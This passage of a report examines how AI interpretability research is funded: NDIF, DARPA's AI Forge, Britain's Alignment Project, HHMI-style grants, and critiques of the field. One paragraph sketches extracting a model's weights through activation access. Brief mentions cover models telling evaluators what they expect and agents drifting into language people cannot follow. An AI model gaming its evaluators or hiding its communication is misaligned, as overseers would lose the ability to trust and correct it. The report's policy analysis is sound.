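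The method let researchers compare whole networks by counting their detectors, years before language models could write descriptions of neurons. But it can only find concepts that somebody has labelled. It could have matched neuron 4e:55 with cats or cars, but not with Nick Cammarata's V shape, because nobody had outlined the Vs.

Bau then applied the idea to networks that generate images. When his group switched off the neurons that matched trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures. When they switched on neurons for doors, the network added a door to a building but usually not to the sky. After moving to Northeastern University, he turned to language models. In 2022 he and his collaborators found where GPT-2 XL seemed to store a fact and edited it so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers later found that the layers where this method located a fact were often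 not the best ones to edit, so it is unclear how well the method identifies where a model stores facts.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, supported the original dissection work, as did the US Navy's research office and several companies. DARPA's programme helped pay for the research on image generators. Open Philanthropy's grants to Bau began in 2022, and his largest NSF award came in 2024. Like Chris Olah, Bau kept studying the same question as the type of model changed. But Olah had one employer at a time, while Bau had several sponsors, so his work could have continued if any one of them had withdrawn.

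### How outsiders experiment on a large model

NSF's largest award to Bau pays for a shared research service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NSF noted when it announced the grant that language models often have more than 100 billion parameters. Few university groups have the computers to run models that large. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a lab would need at least 11 chips just to load the model.

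Commercial services run large models cheaply, but they return only the model's output and perhaps some probabilities. NDIF also lets researchers read and change the model's activations. It keeps a large model running on shared computers, including the DeltaAI cluster at the University of Illinois, so that many people can experiment on the same copy.

A researcher uses NDIF's free software library, NNsight, to write a short program on her own computer. The program specifies a prompt, a layer of the model, and what to do with the activations there. She can try it on a small model first. She then sends it to NDIF, whose computers run the large model up to her chosen layer, carry out her instructions, and run the rest of the model. They send back only the values she asked to keep.

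Suppose she wants to know where a model represents the location of a landmark. She runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and records the activations for both. She then runs the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but replaces its activations at the landmark's name in layer 40 with those from the Colosseum prompt:

- replaced activations: a′(Eiffel Tower, layer 40) = a(Colosseum, layer 40)

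If the model now answers "Rome", the activations she moved probably carried the information that determined the city. She can repeat the experiment at every layer to see where the effect appears and disappears. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for one token at one layer are 16,384 numbers, which take up about 33 kilobytes. She downloads these numbers instead of the whole model, which is about 25 million times larger.

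In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue that a company could use the same arrangement to let outside researchers study a secret model without giving them its parameters. The researchers would send in code to run on the model, and the company would monitor what they did and limit how much they downloaded.

Those limits are essential because an outsider who can set and read a network's activations can copy its parameters without ever opening the file that contains them. Much of a network's work is multiplying a list of activations, x, by a grid of parameters, W, to get a new list, y = Wx. If she sets x to 1 in its first place and 0 everywhere else, y is the first column of W, and by moving the 1 along she can copy the whole grid. She would have to download about as many numbers as the model has parameters.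 With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying 810 gigabytes would take more than two years, and somebody would probably notice.

The design therefore looks reasonable, but for now NDIF mainly shows that it is convenient. It hosts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may already copy, so nobody has a reason to attack it to steal them. A company with a secret model worth billions of dollars would want much stronger evidence of security. There is no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has put its leading models on such a service.

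### What NSF paid, and what happens in 2028

NSF announced a $9 million grant in May 2024, and Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) named Bau as the lead investigator. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal record, shows that the award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF initially committed $1,609,400 and had raised this to $6,191,643, or 69% of the announced total, by August 2025, about a third of the way through the award.

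The $9 million grant comes to $2.25 million a year, which has to cover the service, the software and a national training programme developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges. The grant already funds free remote access to NDIF's models.

NSF doesn't seem to have announced any successor to the award. This matters more for a service than for most research, because a hosted model has to be switched off if nobody pays for the computers and staff, whereas a published paper remains available. Anyone could still run the software on their own equipment, but researchers without large clusters would have to go back to small models. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2025 and planned her thesis around NDIF would have two years left when the award ended.

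NDIF also benefits from a larger public program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to computers, models and data, some of it donated by companies. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, and describes five projects that use its resources. NDIF is the only one of the five about models' internal computations. The others use AI to identify agricultural pests, use AI to plan treatment for cervical cancer, test the security of AI coding assistants, and test how well AI systems can untie knots.

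NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. NSF also invited bids for a single $35 million award to run its operations centre, according to NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. This is encouraging for anyone who needs computing, but general computing time doesn't pay for the engineers who maintain NDIF's software, and NAIRR's permanence depends on Congress continuing to fund it.

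The government is also paying for new models to study. NSF promised $75 million, and the chip company Nvidia $77 million, for the non-profit institute Ai2 to build open AI models for scientists. Ai2 also publishes its training data, so researchers can investigate how a model learned something as well as how it works after training. NSF's contribution is more than eight times what it promised NDIF, though few of the scientists who use these models will study interpretability.

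### Bau's request for sustained funding

Bau was less than a year into the NDIF award when he asked the US government to fund interpretability for longer. In March 2025 he, Tom McGrath of Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT sent a submission to the officials preparing the government's AI Action Plan. They framed the request as a matter of national competition, presumably to persuade the officials.

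They asked the government to provide sustained funding for initiatives such as NDIF, along with grants for new methods. They also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a working group on access to models' internals, and NSF and the departments of energy and defence to set aside computers for interpretability. The submission doesn't specify an amount of money or how many years would count as sustained.

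Bau and colleagues' main argument was about access to models. At the time, OpenAI let nobody outside the company examine the activations of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers studying such models mostly used R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released openly. Among the big American developers, only Meta regularly released large models openly. Bau and colleagues concluded that Chinese AI had taken the lead in the newest interpretability research.

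This conclusion seems exaggerated. An American who studies a Chinese model can publish the results in America and learns much the same science. The more serious problem is that the results may not apply to the models most Americans use. The situation also changed somewhat in August 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, although it kept its best models closed.

Bau and colleagues compared closed AI companies to AOL, which dominated internet access in the 1990s and then lost out to companies such as Google that made the open web easier to use. They thought the winners in AI would likewise be the companies that made models' knowledge understandable. The analogy is weak because Google succeeded without opening its search engine to outside inspection, and AI companies have made a lot of money from models that nobody understands.

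They were also very confident about the science and wrote that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". Google DeepMind's team published its discouraging results on sparse autoencoders in the same month. The submission's better evidence was that researchers had extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. That supports funding the field, but one success with a chess program doesn't show that every mechanism in a language model can be understood.

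The signatories stood to gain, since Bau runs NDIF and McGrath's company sells interpretability. But they had also identified a real gap. Philanthropies pay for projects and companies study their own models, and neither has much reason to maintain a service that everyone can use. In other sciences, governments usually fill this gap, which is why they pay for telescopes and particle accelerators.

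### What came of the AI Action Plan

The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness to attack, together with NSF and the government's centre for AI standards. The proposal was fairly close to what Bau's group had asked for, although others had presumably asked for similar things. The sentence proposing the programme gives no budget or duration.

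In January 2026, DARPA and its partners held a workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In June they published a report with 15 research challenges, and NSF announced the resulting programme, AI Forge. They also asked universities to describe what they could contribute, and DARPA's *AI Forge* records nearly 130 responses.

DARPA's June report, *AI Forge* (2026), defines interpretability broadly, as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans, which resembles the aim of the 2017 programme. It lists five challenges under that heading. One, on finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision, is interpretability in the usual sense. Two more, on automating explanations and on tracing what AI agents do, could involve a model's internals. The other two are about explaining failures without access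 to the internals and checking scientific work by AI systems, so a university could win an "interpretability" award without studying a model's internals.

The report does address one of the field's central worries, that automated explanations could be fluent but unfaithful to the model, and it calls for continuous checks. It also calls for causal claims that an operator can test, whereas the older programme had mostly tested whether explanations helped people.

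AI Forge offers large awards for short periods. In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) listed expected costs of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, for up to a year. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, including overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, a GovSignals page on the programme's site. The cap, which excludes computing, is nearly three times what Bau receives annually from his latest Open Philanthropy grant.

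But a year is short for a university, because recruiting a new researcher can take most of it, so an AI Forge award suits a lab that can move existing staff onto the project at once. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of her time on the project. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, across all topics, so an interpretability group at a large university may first have to compete with colleagues in computer security for that slot.

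The challenges also change every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows the second round, which has only two questions under interpretability, one about predicting failures and the other about establishing what caused them. Checking AI's scientific work has moved to a new heading, and automated interpretability no longer has its own heading. A group could probably fit automated interpretability under one of the new questions, but a researcher who had spent the summer preparing a proposal on it would have had to rewrite the proposal.

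The announcements do not show that money has been spent. In August 2026 the programme's site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The copy from 25 November, 16 months after the Action Plan, listed no awards either. There may be unannounced awards, since the organisers negotiate contracts after choosing the winners.

In a press release, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) listed "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the interests it shares with NSF. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the release as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release doesn't include a source or date for the money. The full amount would fund 26 projects at the first round's cap. If a third of those were on interpretability, the field would get about nine one-year projects.

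### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain took less time to go from announcing funding to awarding it. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and several partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects.

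The Alignment Project supports about a dozen fields, including interpretability, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. Interpretability's share of the money is hard to tell. If the fields shared £27 million equally, interpretability would receive a little over £2 million, roughly a third of the original NDIF grant. The actual share could be very different, because many proposals combine several fields.

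| Programme | Sum announced | What is known to have been committed |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's Explainable AI, 2017–2021 | About $70 million, according to press reports | Twelve teams for up to four years |
| NDIF, 2024–2028 | $9 million | $6.2 million by August 2025 |
| AI Forge, from 2026 | $40 million, as an area of joint interest | No named awards by 25 November 2026 |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | 60 projects by February 2026, in all fields of alignment |

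The Alignment Project gets money from companies and philanthropies as well as the government. Their contributions make the fund larger, but some of these organisations also fund the field in other ways. If Schmidt Sciences or Anthropic cut its spending on interpretability, British grantees might lose funding too.

### Doctorates, tenure and teaching

An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, which is longer than any philanthropic grant for interpretability described so far. A professor who admits a student on a two-year grant therefore takes on at least three more years that she has no money for.

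Universities often fill the gap by paying students to teach. Teaching 20 hours a week for two 15-week terms takes 600 hours a year, or about 30% of a full-time job. A student who has to teach for three of her five years loses nearly a year of research. Her project moves more slowly than it would on a fellowship, but teaching rarely ends it.

Companies sometimes fund students directly. In October 2026, the AI company Mace AI (2026) announced that it would fund a doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's lab at the University of Virginia, which studies interpretability and safety. Greg Frank, Mace AI's chief scientist, said that universities let researchers develop methods that others can inspect and independently verify. The fellowship lasts one academic year and can be renewed, so the guaranteed funding covers perhaps a fifth of a doctorate.

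A doctorate still gives a young researcher an unusual amount of time on one subject, but she needs publications to get her next job. A machine learning thesis often consists of about three papers, which leaves around a year for each after coursework. Bau's work on dissecting networks fitted this pattern well, since he could publish the method, apply it to another kind of network and publish again. A complete account of one model would be harder to divide into papers. A student who spent four years on one and failed might have nothing to show an employer.

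Her professor also has a deadline, because American universities usually give an assistant professor about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post that is very hard to lose. The tenure committee looks mainly at the professor's papers and what other academics think of them. Maintaining a service like NDIF may help the field more than another paper would, but many committees would probably give it less credit.

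A tenured professor has the most secure position in the field and can work on an unfashionable question for 30 years. However, tenure protects only her own salary, often for nine months of the year. Without grants, she may have no way to run experiments on large models. Even with grants, her students leave every five years or so and take much of their practical knowledge with them.

Teaching leaves professors less time for experiments than company researchers have. But their jobs exist because students' fees and state budgets pay them to teach, and demand for AI courses doesn't depend on whether sparse autoencoders work. Teaching also produces new interpretability researchers, although most of them won't stay at universities.

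### Leaving for industry

Thomas Fel spent two years as a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, studying the mathematical structure of large vision models. Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* reports that he then left for Goodfire. He objects to calling AI a black box and prefers "glass box", because researchers can see all the numbers but don't yet know what they mean.

In 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million to Harvard over 15 years to create the Kempner Institute. But the institute's research fellowships are temporary, and fellows have to find another job when they end.

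Fel may have left for other reasons. Goodfire offers colleagues who all work on interpretability, as well as a share in a company that investors value at over a billion dollars. Harvard's article gives no sign that he was short of funding, so his case shows only that a well-funded university can lose an interpretability researcher after two years.

A growing share of people with new AI doctorates go into industry, though there seem to be no figures for interpretability alone. According to the 2024 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, about 41% of those graduating in the United States and Canada in 2011 took jobs in industry, and roughly the same share went into academia. By 2022, about 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. If interpretability follows the same pattern, about seven of every ten doctoral students a professor trains will join companies and two will stay in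 universities.

Graduates who join Anthropic or Goodfire can often do more interpretability research there than at a university, with far more computing power. But they may not be free to publish all of it, and their employer can move them to other work. Governments that pay for doctorates are partly subsidising company teams, as philanthropists do when their grantees leave for industry.

Some researchers keep a university post while working elsewhere. When Schwettmann signed the submission to the government in March 2025, she was chief scientist of Transluce and a research scientist at MIT, where her group had developed some of the first large systems for automated interpretability. Bau instead moved from industry to a university. Two of his three co-signatories worked at organisations founded in 2024.

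## Does longer and freer funding produce better research?

The best evidence comes from biomedicine. Scientists with long, flexible support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, produced far more highly cited papers than similar scientists who relied on ordinary government grants. But HHMI chose scientists it expected to excel, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the funding. Nobody seems to have run a similar comparison in interpretability, where some critics think funders have already been too patient.

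### The Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) pays scientists to run laboratories at their own universities. It chooses people and largely lets them decide what to study. Most American biomedical researchers depend instead on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that mainly funds specific projects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, describe HHMI as tolerant of early failure and interested in long-term success. They write that NIH grants had short review cycles, deliverables set in advance and renewal policies that did not forgive failure.

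A hypothetical researcher can choose between a safe project, with an 80% chance of a decent result within three years, and a bold one, with a 20% chance of a major discovery within three years and a 50% chance within eight. The bold project is a big risk to her career if her funding will end after three years without a result, but it may be the better choice if the funder will overlook one bad review.

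HHMI appoints people who are already stars, so a simple comparison would have been unfair to NIH. The three economists therefore compared about 70 investigators that HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with almost 400 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their record and gave more weight to prizewinners with a higher chance. In a common version of this method, a prizewinner with chance p gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so someone with a 50% chance counts as one person and someone with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person.

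They then compared how much each group had changed:

- effect = (H after − H before) − (C after − C before)

Here H is the average output of the HHMI investigators and C is the weighted average for the prizewinners. If the investigators' average rose from two top papers to five while the prizewinners' rose from two to three, the estimated effect would be two top papers per investigator.

HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations, so the share of their papers in the top 1% rose by about 41% (1.96 ÷ 1.39). They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Flops rose roughly in line with total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. That makes the extra flops weak evidence that the investigators took more risks, though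 people often cite them as proof. Better evidence is that the investigators' work changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new subjects.

Selection is still a worry because the economists could match scientists only on what was in their records. HHMI's reviewers may have known about promising unpublished work. If they were good at picking people who were close to a discovery, those people would have outperformed their matches even with NIH funding.

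The HHMI awards were larger than NIH grants as well as longer and freer, and they brought prestige, which may attract better students and more citations. The study is good evidence for the combination of these features, but it doesn't show which of them a funder should copy.

### Time or money?

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of a grant's size and its length with a survey experiment. They asked professors at about 150 American institutions how an imaginary grant would change their research, and set both features at random.

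Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to pursue risky projects. They also made professors in general less concerned with speed. A realistic change in a grant, of 15–30%, altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. HHMI has since extended its awards from five years to seven, and says this lets researchers take more risk. If the effect scales proportionally, that 40% extension would change the chance of choosing a given strategy by less than three points.

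The professors also cared much more about money than time. Myers and Tham represent the value of a grant as follows:

- value = A^0.8 × D^0.2

A is the amount and D is the duration. By this formula, a professor values $1 million over five years about as much as $955,000 over six, so she would give up less than 5% of the money for 20% more time.

These results are a reason not to expect too much from longer grants, but they describe what professors say they would do. Professors are unusual in that their university usually pays most of their salary and they expect to win other grants. A researcher at a non-profit may lose her job when her grant ends, so two more years of funding give her some of the security that a tenured professor already has. The survey suggests that security and long grants work best together.

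Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant affects who applies more than how the winners behave. This could still be valuable in interpretability, because a seven-year award might persuade a researcher who already takes risks to stay at a university when a company offers her a job, even if it didn't make cautious researchers take more risks. There is little experience with awards this long, because grants of more than six years are exceptionally rare at American universities.

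### When the money arrives late

Even a generous grant does less good if the next one is late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examined R01s that NIH eventually renewed. The R01 is NIH's standard grant for running a laboratory and usually lasts four or five years. About a fifth of the renewed grants had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted at least 88 days. Some gaps arose because Congress passed the budget late, and others because the applicant had to revise and resubmit the application.

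The researchers used tax records to follow about 4,200 people from 600 laboratories that had a single R01 grant. After a funding gap, they were three percentage points more likely to have no recorded job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of those it pushed out of US jobs seem to have left the country, and most published less. The effect was largest for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and undetectable for professors. A gap had no measurable effect in laboratories with several R01 grants.

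The interrupted laboratories may have been slightly weaker to begin with, since each resubmission made a gap more likely. But the results held when Tham and colleagues controlled for the number of resubmissions. If weakness explained the results, they should also have appeared in laboratories with several grants. The study measures careers, so it doesn't show how much science was lost.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that people leave early in a gap, while nobody knows when the money will come. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had started another job by the time the funding arrived.

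A typical gap would be cheap to cover. The median laboratory with one R01 spent $13,900 a month on pay, so covering an 88-day gap would cost about $40,000. An interpretability group with four researchers at $150,000 each would need about $145,000, and a funder with $1 million in reserve could cover nearly seven such groups. But NIH approves only about 20% of renewal applications in a given year, far below the 80% used in this report's renewal arithmetic. A funder that covered every gap would often pay for groups that were about to close anyway. It would do better to decide on renewals early and pay for a few months of orderly closure when it rejects one.

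Like a laboratory with several R01s, David Bau's group has several sponsors. A small non-profit that depends on one grant is much more vulnerable if its funding lapses. Its researchers might do well, because AI companies want to hire them, but the group would lose the people who know how its tools work.

### What carries over to interpretability

Tolerance of early failure is probably the feature of longer, freer funding that applies best to interpretability. Researchers have disagreed about superposition for more than four years, so a funder that demands a clear answer after two years will mostly get answers to easier questions.

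Funding people also suits a field whose methods go out of date, because a researcher with a personal award can change methods without asking permission. Twenty such awards of $500,000 a year would cost $10 million a year, or $70 million over seven years. The largest philanthropies could afford that, though it equals the low end of Longterm Wiki's estimate for annual spending on the whole field.

Researchers with secure funding can still work quickly. Google DeepMind's team wants researchers to test their ideas quickly on measurable tasks, and someone with seven years of salary can set herself two-week deadlines. She can also ignore a deadline for a good reason without risking her job.

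Choosing which researchers to fund would be harder in interpretability than in biomedicine. HHMI can compare long publication records, but few interpretability researchers have ten years of relevant work, and many of those who do are at companies. Citations are also a poor guide to who was right. Some of the field's most cited papers are about sparse autoencoders, which did less than researchers had hoped. The HHMI study used citations as its main measure of success, which limits how far its findings apply to interpretability.

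Computing is another difference. If a researcher has $200,000 a year for computing, and the cost of running her experiments on an up-to-date model rises by 50% a year, her budget in the seventh year would buy less than a tenth of what it bought in the first. A funder could promise her salary for seven years and set the computing budget annually, but much of her work would then depend on an annual decision.

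A long award also can't give an interpretability researcher access to a company's best model. A biologist with HHMI money can order the same fruit flies as anyone else, and the flies will change little in seven years. An interpretability researcher who started a seven-year award in January 2020 would have begun with models older than GPT-3 and ended with AI agents that write software on their own. She might have learned something that applies to both, but only if she chose her questions carefully.

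### The case against patience

All this assumes the research will eventually produce useful results. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that it probably won't. They think the returns over more than a decade have been "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to get fewer resources.

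Their theoretical argument is that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They say a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte, whereas a leading model takes up terabytes. That is a billionfold reduction, and the details left out may include the rare cases that matter most for safety. An explanation that correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9% of requests would still be wrong about a million requests in every billion.

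The point about rare cases is strong, but the point about size is weaker because nobody has to understand a whole model at once. Programmers can't hold a whole operating system in mind either, but they can find the part that causes a fault. Ambitious researchers are trying to find out whether models divide into parts this neatly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with five examples of methods that generated excitement and then disappointed:

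| Method | Their objection | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, 2015 | Neurons respond to unrelated things, and the images are often strange | Partly: the images help people, but less than ordinary photographs do |
| Saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an input | Maps barely changed when researchers randomized parts of the model | Well for some kinds of map, but most of this work isn't mechanistic |
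| Interpreting neurons in BERT, a language model, 2021 | A neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset | Well, as a warning about how to test explanations |
| A circuit in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, 2023 | It took months and explained only part of the behaviour | Partly: the work is now faster, but explanations are still incomplete |
| Sparse autoencoders | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent | Well, for autoencoders |

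They illustrate the first objection with an experiment by Judy Borowski and colleagues, who asked people to predict which pictures would activate part of an image model. People were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs, which is a much simpler method.

In the BERT example, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron, then found a different pattern in another collection of text. This could happen again, which makes the example more damaging than it looks. Nick Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job needs to pass the same test, and so do the millions of neuron descriptions that AI systems have written.

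DeepMind's researchers needed months to find the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components explained the model's behaviour less well. Anthropic's circuit tracing is much faster, but its explanation of a model's behaviour on one prompt may be no more general than the Chinchilla result.

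The autoencoder example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The simple baseline that beat the autoencoders was a probe, which also reads a model's activations, so the result favored one way of looking inside a model over another. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott's newsletter version of the essay, DeepMind responded by deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability. The website version more accurately limits this to sparse autoencoders.

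Their preferred alternative is representation engineering, a way of finding broad patterns across many neurons, such as a direction in the activations that corresponds to honesty, and strengthening or weakening them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge, but later results have given this part of the argument some support. The steering vector that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour was a method of this type, and autoencoders did no better.

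"Roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh for interpretability as a whole. Besides the Sonnet result, Goodfire's researchers identified what an Alzheimer's model was relying on, and probes that need little compute are in commercial use. Leo Gao's defence of ambitious work can serve as a reply for mechanistic interpretability. His group can explain some behaviour with far smaller circuits than researchers needed in 2022, though only in models it trained for the purpose. It is still hard to name a safety problem that anyone has solved by fully reverse-engineering a large model.

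Their argument is about how much money the field should get and for which methods, so it only indirectly affects how long grants should be. A funder who finds it convincing should avoid committing to mechanistic interpretability for ten years, but could still give a good researcher ten years of freedom, expecting the researcher to change methods if the critics turned out to be right.

### Horvitz and West's warning

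In *Science* in 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarizes several ways this could happen.

AI systems increasingly help design and improve other AI systems, so people may see performance rise without knowing why. Agents that communicate with each other may drift away from language that people can follow. Agents that work with someone for a long time may learn a lot about that person's fears and motives, while the person learns little about the agent. Models may also give evaluators the answers they expect. And people may stop asking, because "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

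Horvitz and West say partial understanding is useful if it catches risks early, and they don't think anyone needs to understand every parameter. Pragmatic researchers hold a similar view, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably accept it too. Horvitz and West want AI systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations that people can examine. They also want researchers to study groups of agents and to test models in more realistic conditions. Only some of this work involves looking inside a network. A model's explanations of its own work could be wrong, though, and researchers might need to check them against its internals.

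The warning is a good reason to want more understanding of AI, but it isn't evidence that any particular method will provide it. If the opportunity to understand AI is shrinking, funders should start long projects soon but be wary of any that won't help anyone for ten years.

### Which instruments would help?

The Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 policy memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, raises a similar concern. It cites Amodei's estimate that reliable interpretability could take 5 to 10 years, and forecasts that AI with human-level general abilities could arrive as early as 2027. If both are right, ordinary funding will be too slow, so the memo proposes many other ways for the US government to fund the research.

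The memo acknowledges Hendrycks and Hiscott's scepticism and replies that a safety strategy needs much more than interpretability. That is sensible, but it doesn't answer their complaint that interpretability research has had poor returns.

The proposals address different problems:

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Main difficulty | Use in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused research organisation | A useful tool is too big for one lab and won't make a profit | Someone has to maintain the tool afterwards | Some similar projects |
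| Shared computing | Outsiders can't afford to run large models | It doesn't pay salaries or open closed models | Yes |
| Prize | The funder doesn't know who can solve a problem | Entrants need money before they win | Yes, on a small scale |
| Advance purchase commitment | Nobody will invest in a product without a buyer | The buyer must define success in advance | Apparently not |
| Procurement preference | Customers don't reward developers for interpretable models | Nobody can rank models reliably | Apparently not |

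A focused research organisation (FRO), which the memo doesn't list, suits some of the field's needs. It is a non-profit team that builds one scientific tool or resource within a fixed period, often about five years. The Lean FRO, for example, started in 2023 to develop Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs. An interpretability FRO could build a large collection of models whose mechanisms are known in advance, which researchers could use to check their methods. With 20 staff at $300,000 each and $4 million for computing per year, it would cost $50 million over five years, more than five times the grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

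A focused research organisation would be a poor way to settle an open question such as whether superposition is common in large models, because nobody can promise an answer in five years. Its fixed end date is also a problem for anything that needs upkeep. Transluce and NDIF each resemble a focused research organisation in some ways, and NDIF already has to worry about what happens when its award ends.

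Shared computing has the best record of the five, since researchers already use NDIF to experiment on models they couldn't run themselves. The memo's list of funding mechanisms doesn't include shared computing, although Bau had asked for it in a submission to the government three months earlier.

Prizes let a funder pay only for success. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ideas on how to get a model to report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, most of it in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 each. The contest was a cheap way to collect ideas, but nobody solved the problem. In 2023 Stephen Casper of MIT published two small networks and challenged researchers to work out the rules he had used to label their training data. Two researchers solved both within a few months. A contest like this can have a clear winner because the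 organiser knows the answer, but organisers rarely know the answer for a large model.

Prizes are a bad source of long-term funding. If 20 teams with equal chances compete for $1 million, each wins $50,000 on average, so a team that spends $200,000 on its entry needs someone else to pay for most of it. The winners would probably be companies and well-funded laboratories.

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a specification. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines to encourage manufacturers to supply poor countries. The memo also suggests that the government be an early customer, or "buyer of first resort", for interpretability platforms. Either would help a start-up like Goodfire, which could show investors the promise of future sales.

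The specification is hard to write. A government might promise to buy any detector that catches 95% of deceptive behaviour and wrongly flags only 1% of honest behaviour. If a model is deceptive in one session out of 1,000, in 100,000 sessions the detector would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 honest ones. Fewer than one alarm in 11 would be real. The detector would meet the specification but still create a lot of work for whoever checked the alarms. The tests would also have to use planted deception, because there is no reliable list of natural cases.

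A procurement preference would reward developers whose models are easier to understand. The memo suggests counting a lack of understanding as a cost when agencies compare bids:

- adjusted price = bid + (chance of a hidden fault × cost of the fault)

Suppose a $10 million system has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would cost $30 million, and an $11 million system has a 5% chance because its developer can inspect it better. Adding the expected cost of a fault brings the prices to $13 million and $12.5 million, so the agency should buy the second. This could give developers a lasting commercial reason to fund interpretability, which no grant can do. But nobody knows how to estimate those percentages. The memo acknowledges that ranking models by interpretability is difficult, and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology start developing measures, although this may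 be premature. If agencies favored interpretable systems now, developers might compete to provide convincing but uninformative explanations.

The memo also proposes tax credits for AI companies that do interpretability research. A company could easily claim these by relabeling existing work as interpretability, which would be hard to police. A developer that already has a large team would also get money for research it was going to do anyway.

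None of these instruments would give outsiders access to the best closed models, so the memo's recommendation that agencies also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations may matter more. Under these agreements, government experts would attack systems to find weaknesses, and interpretability researchers would help to fix them. IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* promotes a companion memo that calls for a research consortium of government, AI companies and others. Agreements like these could give researchers real problems and models to work on. The closest existing example is a private arrangement in which OpenAI has let Goodfire's researchers examine its models, though OpenAI can presumably decline to renew it.
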